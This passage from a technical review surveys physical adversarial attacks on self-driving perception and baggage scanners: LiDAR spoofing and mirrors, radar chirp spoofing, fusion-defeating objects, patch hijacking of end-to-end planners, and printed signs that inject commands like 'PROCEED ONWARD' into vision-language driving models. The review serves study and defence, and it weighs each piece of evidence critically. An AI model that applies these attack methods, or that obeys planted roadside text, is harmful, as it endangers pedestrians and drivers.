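In simulation, a removal attack caused an average error of 14.1 metres from the calculated spot, compared with 1.1 metres from random spots. The team then attacked a ground vehicle carrying a VLP-32c from up to 50 metres away and ran three localization programs on the data.

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
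| Injecting a false wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

For comparison, a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway. The attack's reported figures are errors in the calculated position, and no car was steering by that position. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the vehicle followed a known route and used no motion sensor or satellite positioning to locate itself, and the researchers had limited its LiDAR to a range of 50 metres.

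The first version worked best in open areas with few landmarks. In March 2026, some of the same researchers reported an attack for places with plenty of them. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, injected a false wall that kept changing its distance from the car. Scan matching discards any pair of points that are too far apart to be the same spot, so a wall that jumps too far between scans has no effect. If the cut-off is M and a new scan arrives every Δt seconds, the wall's speed v has to satisfy

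v ≤ M / Δt

With a cut-off of 1 metre and ten scans a second, the limit is 10 metres per second. In the simulation, the largest errors occurred at 9.8 metres per second, and halving the cut-off lowered that speed to 4.9.

An attack counted as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. In simulations on a university campus, the moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time and a stationary one 22.8%. In an indoor test with a real VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100% for all three localization programs, two of which also used a motion sensor. That figure comes from analysing each recording 100 times with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks.

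Nagata and colleagues also built a defence that compares estimates of the car's movement from the LiDAR and from the motion sensors, and relies on the motion sensors alone when the two disagree. In simulation, it caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The attack requires a predictable scan pattern, so it may not work on LiDARs with timing randomization or fingerprinting.

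### Shaped objects and mirrors

Instead of using a laser, an attacker can place a real object where the LiDAR will scan it. The object reflects the sensor's own pulses, so the echoes have the right timing and fingerprint. The features that protect newer LiDARs from false signals don't prevent this attack.

One version is a three-dimensional counterpart of the adversarial sticker. The attacker calculates a shape whose LiDAR points confuse the detector, then builds an object with that shape. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes one for a car's roof that hid the whole car from a LiDAR detector 80% of the time. The attack exploits the neural network in the same way as an image attack, so it matters just as much whether it transfers to an unknown detector. It also requires putting a custom-made object on top of the car.

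Mirrors are cheaper and don't depend on the detector's internals. A LiDAR calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and returns the same way, the sensor places the wall behind the mirror, at the full length of the path from sensor to wall. If the mirror is 5 metres from the car and the wall is 7 metres from the mirror, the false point appears 12 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

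Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested whether mirrors can deceive an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR on the roof of a Kia Soul. In the hiding test, they parked the car 4 metres from a half-metre-tall traffic cone and put a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror in front of the cone. They tried four mirror angles, with two ten-second runs at each, and the cone disappeared from the scan at all four. The driving software, Autoware, marked the spot as free road because the mirror had redirected the laser pulses to the ground, so their reflections looked like ordinary road surface.

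Any board of that size would have hidden the cone, but the mirror also doesn't register as an obstacle itself. The attacker still has to put a sheet of glass on the road, though, which a camera or a passing driver may well notice. The car was also stationary, so the test doesn't show whether the illusion would last as the car approached and the angle changed.

Yahia and colleagues did test the appearing attack with a moving car. They mounted 30-centimetre-square mirror tiles at the corner of an intersection and drove towards them at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away. With two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When Autoware was driving, the car stopped for the false object.

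The angle of the mirrors determined when the false object appeared. At 60 degrees, it appeared before the turn and the car stopped early. At 30 degrees, it appeared only when the car was within a few metres, so the car stopped abruptly. In a simulation, a following car then hit the first from behind, but this depended on how quickly the researchers had programmed it to react.

The mirrors cost about $60. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists another model in Ouster's OS1 series among the newer LiDARs with timing randomization, so the mirror attack is not limited to the old Velodyne sensors used in much spoofing research.

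### Radar

Car radars usually send out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal is at a higher frequency, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference. If the frequency rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from an object 10 metres away returns after 67 nanoseconds, when the outgoing signal is about 1.3 megahertz higher. An attacker can therefore move a false object by 10 metres by shifting the fake signal's frequency by that amount instead of changing its timing.

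The attacker also has an advantage in power. An echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes it 16 times weaker. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so doubling the distance makes it only four times weaker.

According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have created false radar objects, hidden real ones by jamming, and changed an object's apparent distance or direction. Some of these attacks worked without knowing the radar's settings in advance, because the attacker could estimate the signal pattern by listening to a few transmissions. Specially structured materials can also create false objects or hide real ones without a transmitter.

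To hide an object from radar, an attacker has to overwhelm the sensor with a strong signal. Faking an object's direction requires precise control of the angle, and making an object seem to move requires a continuous series of matching signals. Researchers have studied radar attacks less than LiDAR attacks. Zhang and colleagues divide the literature into 34 kinds of sensor attack, of which six use LiDAR spoofing and two use radar spoofing. In both radar cases, the error reaches the car's planner only if the car detects objects by radar alone. This seriously limits attacks on robotaxis, but many ordinary cars use radar for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings.

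### Changing pixels inside the camera

An attacker who can't edit a car's image files may still be able to change the pixels as the camera records them. Many camera chips record a picture row by row. If a chip takes 20 milliseconds to record 1,000 rows, a one-millisecond laser flash affects about 50 of them and leaves a coloured band across the picture. Zhang and colleagues' review covers attacks in which lasers made a detector misread traffic lights in this general way. Infrared light, which camera chips can record but people can't see, has caused detections of objects that weren't there and misread signals.

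Sound at the right pitch can disturb the motion sensor in a camera that stabilizes its image electronically or mechanically. The camera then corrects for movement that isn't there and blurs a steady scene. Electromagnetic interference can induce false voltages in a sensor's circuits before the sensor digitizes its signals. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that such interference can disrupt a LiDAR's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even though manufacturers strictly test LiDARs for electromagnetic compatibility.

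These attacks come closest to a pixel-space attack on a working car, but they are less precise. The fast gradient sign method adjusts each pixel separately, whereas a band of light brightens thousands of neighbouring pixels together. In the toy stop-sign classifier with equal positive and negative weights, a uniform change would largely cancel out. An attacker using light or interference therefore has to make large changes or cover something important, such as the lamp of a traffic light. Zhang and colleagues rate the sound attack and false objects made with infrared light as medium in precision, meaning the attacker can aim for a particular error but can't be sure of causing it.

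### Compared with a printed sticker

The most successful poster attack on production cars needed a printed picture and a place to put it. The alternatives differ in cost and in what the attacker must leave at the scene.

| Attack | Equipment | Position | Best result on a moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster | A print | Beside or ahead of the road, unattended | Two production cars displayed false signs on 97% of passes |
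| Mirrors | About $60 | At a suitable angle to the car and to another surface, unattended | A test car stopped for a false object at 8 km/h |
| Laser spoofing | About $2,300 for the device, plus about $11,400 of laboratory equipment | In line of sight, with power and automatic aiming | A detector missed a pedestrian in 96% of scans at 20–30 m from a car at 60 km/h |

Sato and colleagues expect that much cheaper parts could replace the most expensive laboratory equipment. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than skill, because their device combines optics, fast electronics and a tracking system, whereas anyone with the file can print a poster. The spoofer also has to be on site, switched on and aimed whenever a target passes, although its beam is invisible and leaves no trace once the attacker has gone.

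Most stickers on the rooftop failed because they didn't transfer from a public model to a secret one. A laser attack that removes objects avoids this problem because it destroys the data before any model receives them. "Less easily manipulated" is a fair description of LiDAR when the attack makes small, calculated changes or adds false objects in newer sensors, but a poor one when the attack makes real objects disappear.

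## Does combining several sensors stop an attack?

Most of the attacks described so far affect only one sensor. A laser that removes a pedestrian from a LiDAR scan, for example, doesn't remove her from the camera image. Whether the car still makes a mistake depends on how its software combines the two sensors' data.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, which outputs a box for each object it detects. A program then projects the LiDAR's boxes onto the camera image and treats a LiDAR box and a camera box as the same object if they overlap enough. Finally, a fixed rule or another network determines which objects to report. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, explain that Baidu Apollo and Autoware use fixed rules, which are easier to debug and let engineers replace one sensor's network without changing the other's.

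Early fusion merges the sensors' data before detecting anything. In the version that *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes, a program calculates which pixel each LiDAR point falls on, attaches that pixel's visual information to the point, and passes the combined points to a single network. Many recent research models use feature-level fusion, an intermediate form in which separate networks partly process each sensor's data before another network combines the results.

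Suppose a car's camera and LiDAR each give a confidence between 0 and 1 that something is blocking the road, and the car brakes if the combined result is above 0.5. The camera gives 0.1 and the LiDAR gives 0.9. An attacker could have caused this disagreement either by hiding a real obstacle from the camera with a printed pattern or by adding a false one to the LiDAR scan with a laser.

| Rule | Result | If the obstacle is real | If the obstacle is false |
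|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Brakes | Correct | Needless stop |
| Both sensors must agree | Drives on | Collision | Correct |
| Average, LiDAR counts for 70% | 0.66, brakes | Correct | Needless stop |
| Average, camera counts for 70% | 0.34, drives on | Collision | Correct |

The readings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these two numbers can be right both times. A rule that protects against hiding attacks exposes the car to appearing attacks, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues write that, in general, an error in one sensor affects the rest of the system only if it dominates the fusion step. A majority vote with a third sensor would settle the disagreement, provided the attacker had deceived only one of the three.

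### The defender's case

The argument for combining sensors is that an attacker has to produce matching errors in sensors that work on different physics. To make a camera and a LiDAR detect the same false pedestrian, the attacker would need two separate devices to place her in the same spot at the same time. At 30 metres, false LiDAR points one degree to the side of the false image miss it by half a metre, about the width of a person. The attacker also has little time to react, because a LiDAR may scan ten times a second, and a car at 30 mph moves only 1.3 metres between those scans.

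There is good evidence that combining sensors stops simple attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added up to 200 false LiDAR points to recorded scenes without regard to what the camera showed. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models they tested this way. The exception, EPNet, was unreliable even without an attack, when nearly 40% of its detections were false.

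But researchers often recommend fusion without testing it. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception. Of these, 16 proposed multi-sensor defences, often with no evidence that they would stop the attack being studied.

### One object that deceives both sensors

Cao and colleagues used a single object to avoid having to synchronise two devices. A dent in a traffic cone changes where the LiDAR's points land and how light and shadow fall in the camera's picture. Their program simulated both effects and moved the points of a digital model by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, lowering both networks' detection scores together. The attacker needed full knowledge of the networks.

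The researchers tested late fusion with four combinations of networks from Apollo and Autoware. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so it would defeat even a system that needs just one sensor to detect it. In 100 recorded street scenes with the object digitally added, the altered cone and an altered bench succeeded every time, and a toy car succeeded 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the combination. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded only 8% of the time, so most of the effect came from the calculated shape.

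In the simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. The physical tests were more limited:

- The researchers drove a car with a LiDAR around a 3-D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. The network detected the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. This test didn't include a camera.
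- In the laboratory, they used a phone camera and a LiDAR to record a small cone on a miniature road. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary one at 19.

Of the two tests, only the miniature one involved both sensors, and its positions correspond to distances of just 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, too close for a car at normal speed to stop. Cao and colleagues did not test the complete attack on a self-driving car, and they left fusion by neural network to later work.

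Researchers had suggested that adding radar to cameras and LiDAR might make an attack harder. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, then designed an object to deceive all three sensors, made from a piece of cardboard with metal foil and a coloured patch. The patch disrupts the camera's network, and the cardboard blocks or adds LiDAR points. The tilted foil reflects radar waves away from the self-driving car. The foil doesn't have to cover the whole vehicle the attacker wants to hide, because radar discards echoes too weak to stand out from background noise.

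On a real test vehicle, two such objects continuously hid another vehicle from the fusion system. This is stronger physical evidence than Cao and colleagues had. However, the attacker still needs full knowledge of the system and has to hold the objects at calculated positions and angles, for example with drones, which is much more conspicuous than using a sticker.

### Attacking through the camera alone

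An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR models with printed patterns and left the LiDAR data unchanged. All six models merged the sensors' data before the final detection step. The researchers knew the models' internals and first calculated which parts of the image most influenced each model's output.

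Two of the six models were sensitive to almost the whole picture, including empty road. A patch on the road lowered one model's mAP from 82.4 to 35.3 and the other's from 88.6 to 55.3. The same kind of patch had almost no effect on the other four models. A patch on the object to be hidden worked on all six, lowering the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

The object's score fell by 90% with a camera-only model and by an average of 79% with the fusion models. The LiDAR therefore provided little protection, even though its data still contained the object. This is probably because these networks learn from recordings in which the sensors nearly always agree, so training doesn't force them to report a solid object whose camera image looks wrong.

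Cheng and colleagues ran their physical test without a car. They photographed people and a printed patch on a closed road, then used these photographs to replace the front camera's pictures in 30 recorded frames. They kept the original LiDAR data and matched the people's positions to it. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Reusing the LiDAR data is reasonable, because a flat patch would hardly change it, but the test doesn't show how long the effect would last as a car approached.

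Fusion with radar can depend just as heavily on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five research models on recorded drives. They disturbed either the camera images or the radar data, without tailoring the disturbance to any particular network. The table shows the percentage drop in mAP for the two object-detection models at the strongest setting of each disturbance.

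| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Camera: distortion from an added lens | 26% | 23% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 2% | 7% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |

The settings for the two sensors aren't directly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues' explanation of the gap is convincing. Camera-radar models commonly find possible objects in the picture first, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. This filters out most false radar objects, but it also discards radar points from anything the camera missed. These models therefore behave much like the toy rule that gives the camera 70% of the weight.

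### False LiDAR points that match the picture

After finding that fusion rejected careless spoofing, Hallyburton and colleagues looked for false LiDAR points that would be consistent with an unaltered picture. Because a single camera doesn't measure distance, a car in its picture could be anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens through the car's outline. Their frustum attack, named after this shape, puts the false points inside a real car's pyramid, in front of or behind the car. The camera and LiDAR data then both indicate a car in that direction, and the fusion system can report it at the wrong distance.

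In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 real LiDAR points. Adding 20 randomly scattered points 7 metres behind it made the fusion model report the car at that false position. The attacker needed to know only roughly where the real car was, and nothing about the model.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million such attacks on four fusion models and three LiDAR-only models. An attacker could use nearly every real car between 15 and 60 metres away to create a false object, though one fusion model was less vulnerable beyond 40 metres. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so this isn't the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker on the road would have to choose a good combination in advance.

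They also tried the attack on Apollo, which uses late fusion. They altered data from a simulated drive, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting commands in the simulator, where the car made an emergency stop for the false object. In a physical test, they showed that a laser behind a parked car could place false points at different distances along the line of sight, though neither the LiDAR nor the laser was moving. The LiDAR was an old Velodyne VLP-16, which is easier to spoof than many newer models. Software that used radar to check the distance to the real car could detect that the false position was wrong.

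In April 2026, Khan and Hasan falsified both camera and LiDAR data. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian and matching LiDAR points into recorded scenes, and the detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). They assumed that an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer could produce these data but built neither.

The result is less informative than the percentage suggests. The inserted objects came from real recordings, so a working detector should find them. The final detection network, PointPillars, was also originally designed for LiDAR data alone. Measuring how much the false picture contributed would require a comparison test in which only the LiDAR points were false. The experiment also did not test the difficult part of the attack, which is making two devices produce matching signals for a moving car.

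### Which cars have richer data?

Morris's argument covers self-driving cars in general, but sensors differ between these cars, even among robotaxis. Guesmi and Shafique list Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu Apollo among the developers that combine several types of sensor. Waymo announced in 2024 that its sixth-generation robotaxi system would have 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and came to rely on cameras for its driver assistance. The robotaxi service it launched in Austin in 2025 used cars without LiDAR.

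For a car like Waymo's, the argument is reasonable for solid obstacles, as long as the software accepts LiDAR or radar detections that the camera missed. It isn't reasonable for the numbers on speed limit signs. For a camera-only car, "richer" means more pictures from more angles, which can reveal distance but all depend on visible light.

Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, illustrated the difference in a popular video from March 2025. He put up a wall painted to look like the road behind it. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's basic driver assistance, drove through the wall, while a car fitted with a LiDAR made by Luminar stopped. The painting wasn't an adversarial example in the usual technical sense, because it contained no pattern calculated to fool a network. It might have fooled a human driver too.

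Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and that the footage seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before impact. They also questioned Luminar's involvement. In this uncontrolled demonstration, Rober compared two different cars in a handful of runs, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate or separate the effect of the LiDAR from that of the software.

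In principle, a moving car's cameras can detect such a wall by how quickly things grow in the picture. When the car drives from 40 metres away to 20, everything painted on the wall doubles in size, while a real tree 100 metres behind the wall would grow by only 17%. Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with an older Tesla computer didn't stop for the painted wall, so he had to brake, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped by itself. A camera-only car can therefore pass this test, but the two vehicles differed in too many ways to tell whether the cameras, the computer or the software made the difference.

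## Are driving systems built as one large network easier to fool?

Tracking, sign memory and hand-written planning rules belong to staged systems, which use separate programs for seeing, planning and steering. An end-to-end system replaces most of these stages with one neural network, which turns camera images, the car's speed and its navigation goal into a path. A simple controller then converts the path into steering and braking. The network never has to label a stop sign along the way. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls the difficulty of interpreting such systems a major drawback.

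Tesla sells cars that use this design. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 page of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. The system has eight cameras, and Tesla considers it incompatible with rules-based regulation. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, wrote that most other companies still separate perception, planning and control, though Tesla competes with those companies.

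Other designs add a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words, so it can describe a road scene and reason about what to do. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo reasons about a scene before generating a path. The model's existence doesn't show which cars use it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that the need for fast reactions still limits the use of these models for direct control.

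### What happens to the earlier protections

An attacker can target the steering more directly in an end-to-end network than in a staged system. Elluswamy said that in Tesla's network, gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs," which lets engineers train the whole system together. An attacker with a copy of the network could use the same gradients to calculate which pixels most affect the steering.

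But the network also uses more of the scene. If it uses crossing pedestrians, the car in front and several seconds of video, hiding one sign may not change the planned path. Some separate protections also remain. Tesla counts automatic emergency braking events that occur while its system is driving, which implies that emergency braking can still intervene. The driver also has to supervise.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four research planners in *Off the Rails*, with full knowledge of each. Each planner's network scores a fixed list of possible paths, in some cases thousands, and the planner picks the path with the highest score. If braking scores 2.1 and driving on scores 1.9, the attacker only has to shift the difference by slightly more than 0.2 to make the planner choose driving on. No fixed rule then checks the chosen path for collisions. Two of the planners, GTRS-Aug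 and GTRS-Dense, include predicted collisions in their scores, but they calculate these from the same camera images, so an altered image can corrupt the collision predictions as well as the plan.

The researchers tested two attacks on recorded road scenes. One changed pixels in the front camera's picture by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the other, a program pasted the same patch onto the picture of another vehicle in every scene. The figures are the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault. The rates without an attack differ because the two tests used different sets of scenes.

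| Planner | Unaltered, pixel test | Pixel attack | Unaltered, patch test | Random patch | Calculated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch did far less damage than the pixel changes, and it barely affected GTRS-DP. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't print the patch. The benchmark also scores each planned path against a recording, so the car can't correct a bad plan in the next frame.

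DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0% when the researchers only tried to disrupt its internal picture of the scene, but rose to 38.4% when they pushed the planned path towards dangerous driving. They suggest adding a separate safety check after the network chooses its path, which would restore part of the staged design.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end systems in a driving simulator, where each mistake changes what the cameras record next. The attacks simulated blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects in the camera images, and left the other sensors alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, so a car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. In the worst case, the score fell by 99%. Having other sensors therefore didn't guarantee safety,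 though the test covered only one route of 1,130 metres.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models for traffic signs, lane centring and vehicle detection. Although the models had no special training against the attacks tested, their accuracy under attack fell by less than 8% on average, while that of conventional networks fell by 33% to 74%. But resisting existing attacks is easier than resisting one designed for the model, and some of the same researchers later found that patches designed this way worked well on other vision-language models.

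### Steering a car from the vehicle in front

*Beyond Crash*, a February 2026 paper by Sun, Li and colleagues, presents JackZebra, an attack meant to lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses without a crash. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim in a vehicle with a screen on the back. The screen can show any of five patches, designed to make the victim go straight or steer 6 or 18 degrees to either side.

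To make the patches work in different surroundings, the researchers went a step beyond expectation over transformation, which averages over many views. Their program searches for the patch δ that solves

min over δ of [max over b and s of L(δ, b, s)]

Here L measures how far the victim's planned path is from the one the attacker wants. The program repeatedly looks for the changes to the background b and navigation signals s that weaken the patch most, then adjusts the patch to withstand them.

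During the attack, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and a program calculates the steering correction Δφ:

Δφ = −k₁ · l − k₂ · Δθ

The victim is a distance l to the side of the attacker's route and points at an angle Δθ to it, while k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the correction. The screen then shows the closest of the five patches. If the victim turns too little, the attacker can follow up with a stronger patch, so the attack can still succeed after a patch fails. In simulation, the victim's steering changed as intended after only about three quarters of the patch switches, but most of the hijacks succeeded.

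Sun and colleagues tested the JackZebra attack on SimLingo, a driving model with a language component, and TCP, a smaller model without one. An attack counted as successful if the targeted car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. JackZebra succeeded on 34 of 39 routes with each model. Across both models, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. On a single route tested in 14 weather and lighting conditions, it failed in three because of heavy rain and glare.

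They don't report a simulated run with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the patches and how much from a tendency to follow the vehicle ahead.

These results also assume that the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one. To test transfer, Sun and colleagues built patches on one version of TCP and used them against two others on four routes. One target followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other completed 79% to 100% of it. Since all three are versions of the same model, the test is closer to attacking a car after a software update than to attacking an unknown manufacturer's system.

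For the physical test, the researchers used two small robot cars indoors and displayed the patches on a phone mounted on the leading car. A server ran TCP and sent steering commands to the car behind, which should have driven straight. Without a patch, its steering angle averaged 1.4 degrees to the right in one room and 0.3 in the other. In the first room, the "left" patch moved the average to 20.5 degrees left, and the "right" patch moved it to 13.1 degrees right. In the second room, the "right" patch moved it to 10.0 degrees.

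The patches therefore still worked when shown on a real screen and captured by a real camera. But they appeared in a fixed order, so the test left out the feedback that the simulated hijacks relied on, and the robot did not have to handle junctions or reach a destination.

### One patch for several driving models

In April 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested transfer more broadly in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They used three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which combine vision and language in different ways. They built a patch for each model with about 6,000 queries, without using the model's internals, then tested each patch on the other two models.

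In a simulator, the researchers put the patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a highway. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning right into a barrier.

| Scene | Patch built for the same model | Patch built for another model |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 30 km/h | 71.7–84.4% | 58.3–72.1% |
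| Highway, 85 km/h | 73.9–85.7% | 61.7–74.3% |

If this holds outside the simulator, keeping the model secret would give much less protection than it did in the rooftop tests of production cars. Fernandez and colleagues trace most of the vulnerability to the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into features for the language model. Developers often start from a public encoder, so different driving models may share its weaknesses. Combining several models' answers lowered the attacks' success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

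The study measured the models' advice rather than actual driving, and each pairing had only five trials per scene. The researchers recorded how often the models gave unsafe advice without a patch but don't report those rates, so some of the apparent successes may be mistakes the models would have made without the patch.

### Signs that give the model orders

An attacker can use a simpler method on a model that can read, by writing down what it should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested readable signs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and InternVL, a public model. A program chose the wording and colours that worked best across several pictures. On street photographs not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the driving command the attacker wanted 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign.

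They then printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The figures show how often the model told the car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe to do so.

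Ling and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows even less, because the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the model. Across ten models, printed instructions worked up to 98% of the time in simulation. They worked more than 80% of the time when viewed through a ground robot's camera, despite changes in distance, lighting and text angle, and some motion blur.

Attacks that use misleading text work almost as well through a camera as in a digital file because they don't depend on exact pixel values. A "P" remains a "P" in many sizes, colours and lighting conditions. The attacks also exploit a skill that developers wanted the model to learn, which is reading words in ordinary photographs. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average, and digitally added text had much the same effect as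 handwriting.

In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, a calculated patch did much worse than readable signs had. The patch covered 5.5% of the picture and made a model choose the wrong roof for a drone landing only 10% of the time, even though the attacker knew the model's internals. Readable signs succeeded 72.8% of the time with GPT-4o in the same kind of task. The patch test used a different model, which may account for some of the gap.

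Distance still matters because the model must be able to read the text. With a camera like the one in the JackZebra simulations, 20-centimetre letters would be about 13 pixels tall from 10 metres away but fewer than 5 from 30 metres. The car may therefore be within its braking distance before the model can read a small sign, which is too late to affect a decision to stop.

The text's wording and appearance also matter. In one scene, "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another. The models may not always treat the text as an instruction. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a digital contest entry in which meaningless strings misled driving models more than real words did, which suggests that text can also work as a distraction.

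Training a model to ignore all text would be a poor defence, since drivers need to read signs. The model has to distinguish signs it should obey from other text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that turned right because of an advertisement. In another test, the model drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign because its instructions were to go forward.

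Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models that weren't trained specifically to drive. A network trained on road footage may have learned to ignore billboards, because the footage shows drivers ignoring many of them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked Alpamayo, which NVIDIA built for driving, but through its text input, which someone holding a sign at the roadside can't reach. None of the experiments with patches or written signs on these newer designs showed an effect on a production car.

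## Do image attacks work on baggage scanners?

Stickers on road signs change how the sign reflects light. A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag, so a sticker affects the image only by how much of the beam it blocks.

### How an X-ray picture forms

When X-rays of intensity I₀ enter a layer of material, the intensity that comes out on the far side is

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here x is the thickness of the layer in centimetres, and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly each centimetre weakens the beam. The coefficient depends on the material's density, its chemical elements and the energy of the X-rays. The scanner measures I at many points and shows low readings as dark areas.

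Suppose an attacker prints a pattern in ink 0.001 cm thick, with an attenuation coefficient μ of 0.2 per cm. Then μx is 0.0002, so the ink blocks about 0.02% of the beam. On a scale of 0 to 255, this changes a pixel by about 0.05, which disappears in rounding. A finer scale would hardly help, because X-rays arrive as separate photons whose number varies at random. The sensor would have to count about 25 million photons per pixel for that random variation to be as small as the ink's effect.

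Baggage scanners are the best case for Morris's claim. The printed patterns that fooled cameras on the road don't show up in an X-ray image. With the same attenuation coefficient μ, dimming the beam by 10% would take about half a centimetre of material, so the attacker would have to build an object instead of printing a pattern.

Another limit is that an added object can only darken the picture. Each item lets through a share of the beam that reaches it, and these shares multiply, so two items that each pass half the beam pass a quarter together. In the toy stop-sign classifier with equal numbers of positive and negative weights, an attacker who can only darken pixels can use only half of them, so the same shift of 0.01 per pixel lowers the score by 1 instead of 2.

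The colours on the operator's screen don't come from the surface of the items either. Many scanners measure the beam at a low and a high energy and compare the two:

ln(I₀/I) at low energy ÷ ln(I₀/I) at high energy = μ(low) · x ÷ μ(high) · x = μ(low) ÷ μ(high)

The thickness cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the material. If one sheet passes 50% of the low-energy beam and 60% of the high-energy beam, the logarithms are 0.69 and 0.51, and the ratio is 1.36. Two such sheets pass 25% and 36%, and the ratio is still 1.36. The software assigns a colour to the material, typically orange for organic matter, blue for metal and green for mixtures. Where items overlap, the ratio is a blend, so the colour identifies the materials less reliably.

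### Attacking with shape

An X-ray image does not show a printed pattern, but it does show an object's outline and thickness. In *X-Adv*, presented at USENIX Security, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used these to attack detectors that look for prohibited items. They call it the first study of physical adversarial attacks on this kind of detection.

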